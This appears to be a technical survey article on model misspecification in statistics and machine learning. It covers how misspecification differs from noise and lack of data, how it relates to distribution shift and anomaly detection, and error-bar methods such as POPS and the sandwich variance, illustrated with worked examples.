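# Model misspecification as a source of error, and its relation to anomaly detection and out-of-distribution failure

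## What it means for a model to be misspecified

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the process that produces its data. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades. It also occurs in machine learning, because every learning system searches a limited set of possible descriptions, and the right one may lie outside that set. The resulting error can trigger an anomaly detector, appear only when the inputs change, or leave no visible sign.

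The *data-generating process* is the real mechanism behind the data, described as a probability distribution. For a thermometer, it covers both the temperatures that occur in the room and how the instrument turns a temperature into a reading, including its random scatter. A *model family* is the set of all distributions, or all functions, that a model can represent as its parameters vary. The normal (bell-shaped) distributions form a family with two parameters, the mean and the spread. The neural networks of a given design form another, with perhaps billions of parameters. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) defines a model as misspecified when its family does not contain the data-generating process. Otherwise, the model is *well-specified*.

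The modeler has to choose the family before fitting. R. A. Fisher, who founded modern statistical inference in 1922, called this step specification and named it as one of the field's fundamental problems, along with estimation and how estimates vary from sample to sample. According to *Where do statistical models come from?* (Spanos, 2006), statisticians have given specification little attention since.

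### What fitting aims at

Fitting a model requires a score for each member of the family. A common choice is the *likelihood*, which is the probability a member assigns to the observed data, treated as a function of the parameters with the data held fixed. For a coin that lands heads seven times in ten flips, the likelihood of a heads-probability p is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the p that maximizes this expression, which is 0.7.

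With a well-specified model, the estimate closes in on the true parameter as data accumulate. With a misspecified one there is no true parameter to close in on. The estimate still settles down, and it settles on the member closest to the true process by a particular measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution g and a model distribution f,

D(g ‖ f) = E_g [ log g(X) − log f(X) ],

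where E_g means the average over observations X drawn from g. In words: take an observation from the real process, note how far its log-probability under the model falls short of its log-probability under the truth, and average that shortfall over many observations. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since the order matters. If the truth is a fair coin and the model gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.51 in natural logarithms; swap the two and it is 0.37. A model that gives probability zero to something that does happen has an infinite divergence from the truth.

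*MLE under model misspecification*, a 2016 lecture for an introductory Stanford course, derives the link between likelihood and divergence in two steps. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of a member f approaches E_g[log f(X)]. That quantity equals E_g[log g(X)], which is the same for every member, minus D(g ‖ f). So in the limit, the member with the highest likelihood has the smallest divergence. Halbert White rigorously stated the conditions for this result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982).

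This closest member is the *best-fitting member* of the family, and econometricians call its parameters "pseudo-true". *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes them as the actual target of the fit, and a dangerous one if the scientist wanted some other quantity. Training with a different measure of closeness can lead to a different best-fitting member, but squared error and likelihood often lead to the same one. For two normal distributions with the same spread σ, the divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², so a model with normal noise of fixed spread has the same best-fitting member under either measure.

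### Where a family can go wrong

The most familiar kind of misspecification is a wrong functional form, as when the model family contains only straight lines but the true relationship is curved. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) discusses logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If the sum should contain a curved function of an input rather than the input itself, no choice of weights reproduces the true probabilities. The model can also be misspecified when the weighted sum is correct but the random part of the outcome does not follow the logistic distribution.

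That second failure concerns the noise, the variation in outcomes that remains when the inputs and the true process are known. Kato and colleagues consider a regression model that assumes normal noise when the true noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Even with unlimited data, the model can only learn the closest normal distribution, which still differs from the true one. In their driving example, a lane splits in two and a car should go left or right, so the distribution of correct outputs has two peaks. A model with a single normal peak predicts the average of the two, which steers the car between the lanes.

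Many models also assume that observations are independent. An analysis that treats ten readings from each of a hundred patients as a thousand independent readings will greatly understate its uncertainty, even where its averages are right. Analysts can often test for this kind of fault. *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi's review of White's later book on misspecification, mentions tests of whether the random shocks in a time series follow a pattern over time.

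An omitted variable is harder to classify. Suppose a regression of income on schooling leaves out parental wealth, which is correlated with both. The coefficient on schooling then includes part of the effect of wealth, and textbooks call the difference bias. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, reject that word for regressions that only describe an association, because they hold that the shorter and longer regressions measure different quantities and neither is the "true" one. They have a point unless the coefficient is read as the effect of another year at school. That reading is a causal claim, and the model family is wrong for it.

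Finally, a category may be missing. A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" has to divide all its probability between them, so no setting of its parameters can make it right about a photograph of a fox. If the data-generating process includes foxes under their own label, its KL divergence from every model in the family is infinite. Training would not reveal the missing category if the training photographs contained no foxes.

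### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², without noise, and the inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The model family is all straight lines, and the measure of fit is squared error. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) defines the best line for a whole population without assuming that the true relationship is linear. With one input, its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The covariance is the average of x³ minus the product of the averages of x and x², or 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. The variance of x is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its intercept is −1/6 and the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6.

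The true curve differs from this line by x² − x + 1/6, which is 1/6 at both ends of the interval, −1/12 in the middle, and zero near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. The average squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056, so a typical error is about 0.075. No other line does better on this population, so more data cannot bring a line's average squared error on it below 1/180. A small sample can hide this error, since a line through two observations fits both exactly. As observations accumulate, the average squared error on the training data rises towards 1/180, while the average on fresh data falls towards it.

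Berk and colleagues split the gap between an observation and the best line into noise and what they call nonlinearity. In this example the noise is zero, so the whole gap is nonlinearity. The gap averages zero and has no correlation with x, so checking the residuals for a nonzero mean or a correlation with x would not reveal the problem. A plot of the gap against x would reveal it, since the line is too low at the ends and too high in the middle. Adding a squared term fixes the misspecification, because the family a + bx + cx² contains the truth, and any three distinct observations determine the coefficients exactly.

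### Shift, anomalies and unfamiliar inputs

So far we have considered only one distribution of data, but the data a system encounters in use often has a different distribution from its training data. This difference is called *distribution shift*. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the example of a spam filter that took a few years to develop, during which the types of spam may have changed.

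In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The *density ratio* measures the shift for each input as its probability density in use divided by its probability density in training.

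In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and output changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives two examples from lending. Rising wages change applicants' incomes, which is a covariate shift, while a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy is a concept shift. The wage example is purely a covariate shift only if borrowers with a given income repay as reliably as before, and general inflation would change that. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a predictor can itself cause a concept shift when its predictions inform decisions about the people they concern.

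*Anomaly detection* means flagging observations that are improbable or unusual under a model of normal data, as a bank does with card payments. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether an input came from a distribution other than the training distribution. An *OOD failure* is a large rise in a model's error on data from such a distribution. Detectors may flag inputs that the model handles well and miss others on which it fails.

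Behind these terms lie three comparisons.

| Compare | with | Name for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| the training distribution | the model family | misspecification |
| the distribution in use | the training distribution | distribution shift |
| the data in use | the fitted model | a high anomaly score |

Misspecification, anomalies and distribution shift are easy to confuse, but the parabola example shows that misspecification can cause alarms without the other two. Suppose an engineer uses the fitted line, x − 1/6, as an anomaly detector that flags any observation more than twice the line's typical error away from it. Even if the process and the inputs stay exactly as they were in training, the detector flags every observation with an input below about 0.018 or above about 0.982. These observations, about 3.6% of the data, are ordinary and lie exactly on the true curve, so the alarms come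 from the misspecification alone.

If the process then changes so that the outputs follow y = x − 1/6, this is a concept shift at every input but two. The detector does not flag it, because the new data match the fitted line perfectly. An OOD detector that uses only the inputs, as is usual when the correct output is not yet known, would also miss the change because the inputs are the same as before.

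### Wrong relative to what

Whether a model is misspecified depends on what people use it to describe. Shalizi points out that a family can match one aspect of the data, such as the average outcome for each input, while getting the rest of the distribution wrong. Buja and colleagues call a fitted quantity well-specified when its value does not depend on where in the range of inputs the observations fall. The slope of a regression line is well-specified if the average outcome follows a straight line, even if the noise is not normal or equally large everywhere. The slope of the best line through the parabola is not, because inputs from another interval would give another slope. Being well-specified is therefore a joint property of the quantity and the process that generates the data.

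A prediction rule can be right for one population without holding in general. Berk and colleagues imagine an industry in which income rises with education along the same curve for women and men. If the two groups differ in how much education they have, lines fitted to each will differ in slope, and each will be the best linear predictor for its own group. An analyst would be mistaken to conclude from the difference in slopes that employers reward women's and men's schooling differently. McCullagh (2002), in *What is a statistical model?*, sets a stricter requirement, that inference from a model is possible only if the model extends naturally to the domain the inference is meant to cover. For a prediction, that domain includes all future cases.

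By these standards no real model is well-specified. Buja and colleagues likewise treat well-specification as an ideal and say that in practice there are only degrees of misspecification. But a model can be too misspecified to be useful. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on covariate shift, describes a straight line through a wildly fluctuating curve as "totally misspecified" and unable to give meaningful predictions, so the theory there deals with models that are approximately correct.

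A model can also fit the data exactly and still be wrong for its purpose. Economists often estimate the effect of a treatment with an instrument, a source of random variation that moves some people into treatment, such as a lottery for places on a training course. In the simplest model, the course has the same effect on everybody. With a single instrument, the model's equation has an exact solution, so there is no leftover error to inspect. Under standard assumptions, that solution is the effect on the people whose attendance depended on the lottery. If the aim was to estimate the average effect on everyone, Andrews and colleagues count the model as misspecified whenever the two effects differ. They call this econometric rather than statistical misspecification. A larger sample from the same lottery would still leave no error to inspect, because the equation would still have an exact solution.

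## How misspecification differs from noise and from lack of data

Besides noise and misspecification, a model's prediction can miss because of *ignorance*, which means that there are too few data to tell which member of the family is best. For squared error and a model that is linear in its parameters, such as a straight line, the three contributions add up:

average squared error = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − b(x))²] + E[(b(x) − f(x))²].

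Here m(x) is the true average outcome at input x, b(x) is the prediction of the best-fitting member, and f(x) is the prediction of the member that training found. The terms are, in order, noise, misspecification and ignorance.

Suppose the outcomes in the parabola example also scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared error then divides roughly as follows.

| Fit | Noise | Misspecification | Ignorance | Total |
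|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 100 observations | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.0159 |
| Line, 10,000 observations | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | below 0.0001 | 0.0156 |
| Parabola, 100 observations | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |

Fitting the line to a hundred times more data barely reduces its error, while adding one parameter removes about a third of it. Neither change affects the noise. Only adding another input that explains some of the scatter would reduce the noise.

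### Checks, and how they mislead

Repeating a measurement at the same input shows how much noise there is. If many outcomes recorded at x = 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.1, that is the noise level at that input, regardless of the model fitted. Repeated measurements understate the noise when they share a disturbance. For example, if a thermometer drifts from day to day, ten readings taken within a minute will agree far more closely than ten taken in different weeks.

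An unrecorded cause can also look like chance when measurements are repeated. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion in detail. Recording another input can make such noise predictable. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes classes that overlap until a further dimension separates them. But a model with more inputs needs more data, so reducing noise this way increases the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Haußmann and colleagues also point out that this has a limit, since in standard quantum mechanics no extra input would predict when an atom decays.

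If the error on fresh data is still falling as the training set grows, some of it was due to a lack of data. If the error has levelled off, what remains is noise, misspecification or both, and this test cannot separate them. The test is misleading when the new data come from the wrong part of the input range. For example, thousands more observations near x = 0.5 do little to determine the slope of a line. The test is also misleading when a network gets stuck at a poor solution during training, because the error can level off even though the model family contains a much better solution. Haußmann and colleagues count training as a separate source of error, because two runs on the same data can end at different members of the family, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Training the network again from other starting points may reveal the problem.

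One can check for misspecification by enlarging the model family and seeing whether the error on fresh data falls. Training error is unsuitable for this check because a larger family that contains the old one always fits the training data, including its noise, at least as well. Kato and colleagues explain that even the result on fresh data can mislead. The best member of a larger family is harder to find, so ignorance can rise by more than misspecification falls. If the new family does not contain the old one, it may also lie further from the truth. They therefore recommend a nested sequence of families, each containing the one before. They also warn against relying on the theorem that a large enough neural network can represent any function, because training may not find the right network and the number of units it needs may be impractical.

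Enlarging a model can also fail to reduce its misspecification error. Adding a term in (x − ½)³ to the line leaves the error on the parabola at exactly 1/180, because the gap between curve and line is symmetric about the middle of the interval and the new term is antisymmetric. An analyst who tried only this extension would wrongly conclude that the line was adequate.

### Three sources, two names

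Most of the literature has only two terms for these three sources of error: *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is noise, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Kato and colleagues find three ways of placing misspecification in this scheme. Some researchers assume that the model family is large enough to contain the truth, so the question does not arise. More commonly, researchers overlook misspecification that exists. In both cases, epistemic uncertainty covers only the distance from the fitted model to the best-fitting model in the family. Other researchers also include the distance from that best-fitting model to the truth. Two papers can therefore use "epistemic uncertainty" for different quantities, which makes their methods hard to compare.

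The usual formula splits the variance of a prediction into two parts. The first, which represents noise, is the outcome variance at given parameter values, averaged over the plausible values. The second, which represents epistemic uncertainty, is the variance of the average prediction across those values. A modeler computes both from members of one model family, so the formula has no term for misspecification. If the noise level is a fitted parameter, its estimate also includes the error from misspecification. For the line in the table, the estimated noise variance would be about 0.0156, while the true value is 0.0100.

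*Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, also reports that when a model has a large bias, its aleatoric estimate exceeds the true noise. *JUCAL* (2026) accepts that this happens when the model family is too small, but argues that the inconsistency disappears once the models are expressive enough. That is right in principle, but a modeler still has to know when the family is large enough. Larger models can also cause another problem, as *Position* cites work in which epistemic estimates collapsed as Bayesian networks grew.

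*Can we trust our models?* (2026) defends part of the practice for second-order models, which output a distribution over possible predictions rather than a single one. It proves that if such a model is calibrated in its epistemic uncertainty, the spread of that distribution cannot encode the model's bias, so the two sides agree on the main point. But it holds that a model calibrated in this way can still be trusted locally.

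### Why an ensemble shares its members' error

Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting weights or their share of the data, and measuring how much the models' predictions disagree. Kato and colleagues object that the models usually all belong to one family, so their disagreement doesn't include misspecification. If an analyst splits a very large sample from the parabola into ten parts and fits a line to each, all ten lines will lie close to y = x − 1/6. At x = 0 they will all predict about −0.17, but the true value is 0. With more lines, the analyst could measure the disagreement more precisely but still would not detect the error the lines share.

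An ensemble can represent distributions outside its members' family, since an average of several normal distributions can have several peaks. But this helps only if the members learn different distributions. In the example of the road that splits in two, suppose that half the drivers pass two meters to the left of the center and half pass two meters to the right. After 10,000 recorded drives, the statistical uncertainty of the mean position is about two centimeters, so every member learns nearly the same normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about two meters. Averaging these distributions adds no second peak.

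An engineer who looked only at the epistemic estimate would see no problem. The noise estimate is large, and it is correct as a standard deviation, but it does not show that the middle is the one place to avoid. Repeating the measurement does reveal the misspecification in this case, because a histogram of many drives through the same fork has two peaks. Using a family of two-peaked distributions would fix the misspecification.

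### Systematic, ontological, or a matter of experiments

Recent taxonomies agree that model error needs separate treatment but differ on how to classify it. Haußmann and colleagues classify uncertainty by its source as well as its nature. Physicists call a source statistical if it shrinks as data accumulate and systematic if it persists until someone corrects the underlying assumptions. Under this scheme, misspecification is *systematic epistemic* uncertainty, epistemic because it concerns the model rather than randomness in the outcomes, and systematic because it would remain even with unlimited data. Haußmann and colleagues put distribution shift in the same category, since more data from the original distribution would not remove it either.

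"Systematic" has another meaning in particle physics, where researchers often train classifiers on simulated collisions. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain that an imperfect simulation may only make the classifier less effective. The systematic uncertainty in the result comes from a mismatch between the data used to measure the classifier's performance and the data physicists apply it to. A classifier from too small a model family need not bias a measurement if physicists know its error rates on real data.

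*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) treats model error as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Fauriat calls it *ontological* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and models. He treats it separately because an omission does not widen the error bars. For example, he says the financial risk models used before 2008 left out the scenario of mortgage pools in different regions failing together, so they did not give it a wide interval. He concludes that no formal method working within the chosen frame can address this uncertainty. Fauriat notes that a language model wrote the essay's prose.

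This is convincing for the classifier that has no label for foxes and no foxes in its training data, but it is too strong for the parabola, where a plot of the residuals from the same data reveals the fault. A wider frame can reveal the faults of a narrower one even if, as Fauriat holds, any formal remedy is another frame with its own omissions.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, instead define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment could reduce, so its boundary with noise depends on the experiments available. They measure it by the expected information gain, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of one's beliefs before the experiment minus the average entropy afterwards. For example, when a language model gives varying answers to an ambiguous request, the variation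 is reducible if the system can ask the user what they meant; otherwise it is effectively noise.

This usefully separates noise from ignorance, but it does not capture misspecification, because it computes the gain over a fixed list of possibilities. In the paper's illustration, a baker asks relatives to rate cakes flavored with vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee. If the family's favorite would have been cinnamon, the ratings can still bring the baker's entropy close to zero by putting nearly all belief on one of the four flavors.

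The dispute is partly about words, but the label matters when it guides spending. Someone told only that a model has high epistemic uncertainty may pay for more data, which would not reduce misspecification. Haußmann and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the components of epistemic uncertainty separately, each with its own remedy.

### A case with almost no noise or ignorance

In most applications, misspecification, noise and lack of data all contribute to the error, and it is hard to say how much comes from each. Atomic simulation is an exception. Materials scientists compute the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces on them, with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate and slow quantum calculation. To simulate many atoms for a long time, they replace DFT with an *interatomic potential*, a faster model fitted to DFT results.

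Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, list the conditions that make such fits a clean test of misspecification. Repeating a DFT calculation gives almost exactly the same answer, so there is hardly any noise. There can be far more training data than parameters, so lack of data causes little uncertainty. Yet no choice of parameters matches all the data, and the remaining error is almost entirely due to misspecification.

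The standard Bayesian error bars are at their worst here. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it with the data to give a *posterior* distribution. For N observations, the posterior weight of a parameter value θ is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−N L(θ)),

where L(θ) is the average loss per observation, that is, the average negative log-likelihood. Take a value whose loss is just 0.01 higher than the best and whose prior weight is the same. After 100 observations it is e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as probable as the best value. After 10,000 it is e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as probable, or effectively impossible. The posterior therefore shrinks to a point, whose large-sample behavior has a theory of its own. Only differences in loss between members matter, so the posterior shrinks in this way however badly the best member fits.

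Swinburne and Perez judge a distribution π over parameters by its *generalization error*,

G = −⟨ log ∫ p(y | x, θ) π(θ) dθ ⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all data. In words: let every parameter value make its prediction, mix the predictions according to π, and take the average negative logarithm of the probability density that the mixture gives to the true outcome. Standard fitting minimizes a more tractable quantity, in which one takes the logarithm for each parameter value first and averages over π afterwards. That quantity is never smaller than G, and a single point minimizes it, because a mixture of losses cannot be lower than the lowest loss. G can reward a spread, since one parameter value may suit one observation and another value the next.

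If the posterior is a single point and the noise is normal with standard deviation ε, a prediction that misses by r adds r²/(2ε²) to the generalization error, apart from a term that does not depend on the parameters. For the line through the parabola, this added error averages about 28 when ε is 0.01 and about 2,800 when ε is 0.001. As the noise goes to zero, it grows without limit, in proportion to 1/ε².

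This divergence depends on fixing ε at the simulator's own scatter, as Swinburne and Perez do. If the analyst fitted ε instead, it would grow to absorb the misfit and nothing would diverge, but the analyst would then be treating a repeatable error as random. That is a practical problem in materials science. The energy of a crystal defect, for example, is a difference between two very similar simulations, so most of the model's error cancels. Estimating the error separately for each simulation ignores this cancellation and greatly overstates the uncertainty of the difference. Parameter uncertainty accounts for the cancellation correctly, because the same parameters produce both energies.

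### Error bars from pointwise fits

For every observation, π must give some weight to parameter values that reproduce it exactly, or the generalization error diverges as the noise vanishes. Swinburne and Perez call the set of all such values for one observation its *pointwise optimal parameter set*, or POPS. For a straight line and the observation (1, 1), this set is every line through that point. Under misspecification, no parameter value belongs to all the sets, so π must keep a nonzero width no matter how much data there is.

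Their method looks in each set for the member with the lowest loss on the whole training set. For linear models there is a formula,

θᵢ = θ̂ + (rᵢ / hᵢ) A Fᵢ,

where θ̂ is the ordinary best fit, rᵢ is its miss at observation i, Fᵢ is the list of input features, and A is the inverse of the average of FFᵀ. The number hᵢ = FᵢᵀAFᵢ is the *leverage* of the observation, a measure of how unusual its features are and how strongly it can pull the fit. The method then draws the smallest box, in suitably rotated coordinates, that contains all the pointwise fits and treats every parameter value inside it as equally likely. Swinburne and Perez prefer the box to the pointwise fits themselves, because those gave good worst-case bounds but underestimated typical errors.

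In the noiseless parabola example, the best line overall has slope 1. The best line through (1, 1) has slope 1.25, and the best line through (0.5, 0.25) has slope 1 but lies 1/12 lower than the overall best line. When the line is required to pass through each observation in turn, its slope ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 and its height at x = 0.5 ranges from 0.25 to 0.375. Combining any slope and height from these ranges gives predictions between 0.625 and 1 at x = 1, so the true value, 1, is at the upper edge. With 10,000 observations and an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.01, the Bayesian posterior for the line's height at x = 1 has a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, which leaves the true value more than 800 standard deviations from the mean.

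Swinburne and Perez tested the box on tungsten, using a potential with 1,596 parameters and up to 129,853 training values. The share of test values outside the predicted range fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training data grew. The average error the method predicted was only 23% above the real one, so the range was not trivially wide.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error bars also hold for quantities that materials scientists want to know. They drew 500 potentials from the box for tungsten and ran every simulation with each one. The DFT value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces. One likely reason is that 500 random draws seldom come near the corners of a box with so many dimensions.

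The team computed the stiffness of 13 crystal structures, and the formation energy and volume of 12 of them relative to the thirteenth. The range contained the DFT value in every case, although none of these properties was in the training data. The ordinary best fit overestimated the energy barrier for an atom to hop into a neighboring vacancy by about 0.5 electronvolts, and the ensemble's spread gave an appropriate estimate of that error. By contrast, Perez and colleagues note that ordinary ensembles of neural-network potentials are typically overconfident, as one would expect when the noise is weak and the members belong to the same model family.

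They also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a neural network trained on materials from across the periodic table. They kept the network fixed and fitted a linear correction to its output, using 256 internal features per atom. About 1% of test energies fell outside the range. This only partly extends the method to networks, because the parameter uncertainty covers the correction but not the network's own weights.

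### When the bars are too wide

The error bars that contained the true values were sometimes much wider than necessary. In the tests by Perez and colleagues, the standard deviation of the predictions was close to the typical error for formation energies and stiffness, but about twice the error for volumes and four times for crystal surface energies.

Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification*, make this objection and add that the box can contain physically impossible models. Some of the potentials they drew for aluminium gave vibrations with imaginary frequencies, which would mean that the crystal falls apart. They therefore apply physical constraints twice. They first require every pointwise fit to satisfy the constraints, such as having only real vibration frequencies. They then draw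 models from the new box and reject any that break a constraint, since the corners of the box can still contain bad models. For a small potential with 91 parameters, only 7.2% of 418 draws passed. For one with 684 parameters, 95% passed, though there were only 21 draws.

The constraints narrow the error bars mainly for the quantities they concern. When Simmons and colleagues forced a neural-network potential to match the measured elastic constants of aluminium to within 1%, the spread in those constants shrank, but the predicted barriers for moving atoms barely changed. They take this as a sign that the constraint did little harm elsewhere, though it also did little to improve the barrier predictions. Except where the team used experimental values, all these error bars describe the distance from DFT rather than from nature. The team points out that DFT is itself misspecified, because it relies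 on an approximation that comes in many versions, each giving different forces for the same atoms.

*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) traces a different weakness to the formula for the pointwise fits, which divides by the leverage. An observation that hardly influences the fit has a leverage near zero, so the correction needed to reproduce it can be arbitrarily large. The paper instead uses a jackknife, which measures how the fit changes when one leaves out a whole arrangement of atoms. This removes the arrangement's energy and forces together, because their errors are related. The paper then multiplies the resulting uncertainties by a single factor chosen to match the errors on held-out data, a calibration step that POPS lacks. A simulation that reaches arrangements unlike any in the held-out data may need a different factor.

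## Theory of learning with a misspecified model when the data do not shift

The posterior for an interatomic potential shrinks to a point even when the best potential fits badly. Statisticians have proved similar results for a wide range of models, assuming that training and future data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a misspecified model still converges, but its usual error bars can be badly wrong.

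Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the maximum likelihood estimate of a misspecified model has a well-defined limit. White built on this work to give conditions under which the estimate converges to the best-fitting member of the model. White also showed that the standard likelihood-based significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified.

The main conditions for these results are that only one parameter value fits best and that the fitting procedure finds it. Neural networks don't meet the first condition, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function, so the theory below applies to them only by analogy.

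### The sandwich formula

How far is the estimate likely to be from the best-fitting member after n observations? Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood of a single observation, ℓ′ for its slope in the parameter θ, and θ* for the best-fitting value. Two averages over the true distribution g determine the answer:

A = −E_g[ℓ″(θ*)] and B = E_g[ℓ′(θ*)²].

A is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak, θ*, and a sharper peak gives a more precise estimate of the parameter. The average slope at θ* is zero, so B is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations.

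Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, derives the formula from a short approximation. The estimate θ̂ is the value at which the slopes of all n observations sum to zero. Near θ*, that sum is roughly a straight line in θ, so

0 ≈ Σ ℓ′(θ*) + (θ̂ − θ*) Σ ℓ″(θ*).

Dividing by n and rearranging shows that θ̂ − θ* is approximately the average slope divided by A. An average of n independent slopes has variance B/n, so the variance of the estimate is B/(A²n). With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the variance is

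A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the *sandwich* formula, with B as the filling between two slices of A⁻¹.

The usual variance formula, A⁻¹/n, agrees with the sandwich only if A = B. This equality holds when the model is well specified. The probabilities under f_θ add up to 1 for every θ, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. This implies that ℓ″ + (ℓ′)² averages to zero when f_θ generates the data, so A = B. If the data come from a distribution outside the family, A and B may differ.

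### Counts that vary too much

Suppose an analyst records the number of calls to a helpline on 100 days and fits a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. Its single parameter λ is both the mean and the variance. In reality the calls average 5 a day with a variance of 20, because some days are much busier than others.

The log-probability of a count x is x log λ − λ − log x!, and its slope is x/λ − 1. At λ = 5 the slope averages zero whatever the shape of the true distribution, so the best-fitting member has the right mean. The second derivative is −x/λ², so A = 5/25 = 0.2, and B = 20/25 = 0.8.

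The usual variance is 1/(0.2 × 100) = 0.05, which gives a standard error of 0.22. The sandwich variance is 0.8/(0.2² × 100) = 0.2, which gives a standard error of 0.45. The analyst's nominal 95% interval extends 0.44 to each side of the estimate, just under one true standard error, so it covers the mean about 67% of the time. A test at the 5% level would reject the true hypothesis that the mean is 5 about a third of the time. More data would not help, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate. After 10,000 days they are ten times smaller and coverage is still about 67%.

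An analyst can remedy this by estimating A and B from the sample. The resulting sandwich variance is the sample variance divided by n, the textbook formula for the variance of a mean. According to Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, the sandwich variance is also the lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators when the true model is unknown, so a more sophisticated method would gain little.

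Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, warn that sandwich intervals may behave poorly in small samples, partly because they treat an estimated variance as exact. Geyer points out that the limit theorems behind the sandwich give no way to tell whether a particular n is large enough, and recommends simulation to find out. The formula also assumes independent observations, so with repeated readings from the same patients, the analyst has to add up the slopes within each patient before computing B.

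Even a perfect sandwich interval describes only the distance from the estimate to the best-fitting member. With 100 observations from the noiseless parabola, the usual standard error for the line's slope is 0.026 and the sandwich standard error is 0.032. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error therefore covers the best-fitting slope, 1, about 88% of the time, and using the sandwich standard error instead fixes the coverage. But both standard errors shrink towards zero as data accumulate, while the line's misfit stays the same. POPS error bars keep a width that reflects this misfit.

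### White's information matrix test

White turned the equality of A and B into a test for misspecification. The analyst computes (ℓ′)² + ℓ″ for each observation at the fitted parameter and averages the results. If the model is well-specified, the average should differ from zero only by sampling error. The test is called the *information matrix test* because A and B are both known as the information matrix when they are equal.

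For the Poisson model, the average is the sample variance minus the sample mean, all divided by the square of the sample mean, so the test checks whether the variance equals the mean. For the helpline, the expected value is (20 − 5)/25 = 0.6. If the counts were Poisson, the standard deviation of the statistic would be about 0.028, which puts this expected value about 21 standard deviations from zero.

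A variance of 6 instead of 20 would give an expected value of only 0.04, or 1.4 standard deviations, so the test would usually fail to detect the misspecification at this sample size. But the misspecification would also do little harm, because the nominal 95% interval would still cover the mean about 93% of the time.

A misspecified model can pass the test. For example, if every count is either 2 or 6 with equal probability, the mean and the variance are both 4. Then A = B and the Poisson standard error is correct, even though the model gives most of its probability to counts that never occur. The test detects only misspecification that breaks this equality. It also performs poorly with many parameters and few observations, because it must estimate many matrix entries.

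### What the posterior converges to

Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the Bayesian posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values as data accumulate. The set contains only one value if a single value fits best, but when several tie for the best fit, the posterior need not converge to anything.

A coin example from Grünwald and van Ommen illustrates this second case. The model allows only two values for the probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, with equal prior weight. The coin is fair, so both values are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, an excess of 100 heads over tails is not unusual, yet it gives odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1 for 0.8. As the flips continue, tails may come to outnumber heads by as much, which would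 give equally extreme odds for 0.2.

If the true probability is 0.6, then 0.8 is the better member and the posterior eventually concentrates on it, but misspecification slows this down. After 50 flips, tails outnumber heads about 6% of the time, and the posterior then puts more weight on the worse member. If the true probability were 0.8, this would happen about one time in two million.

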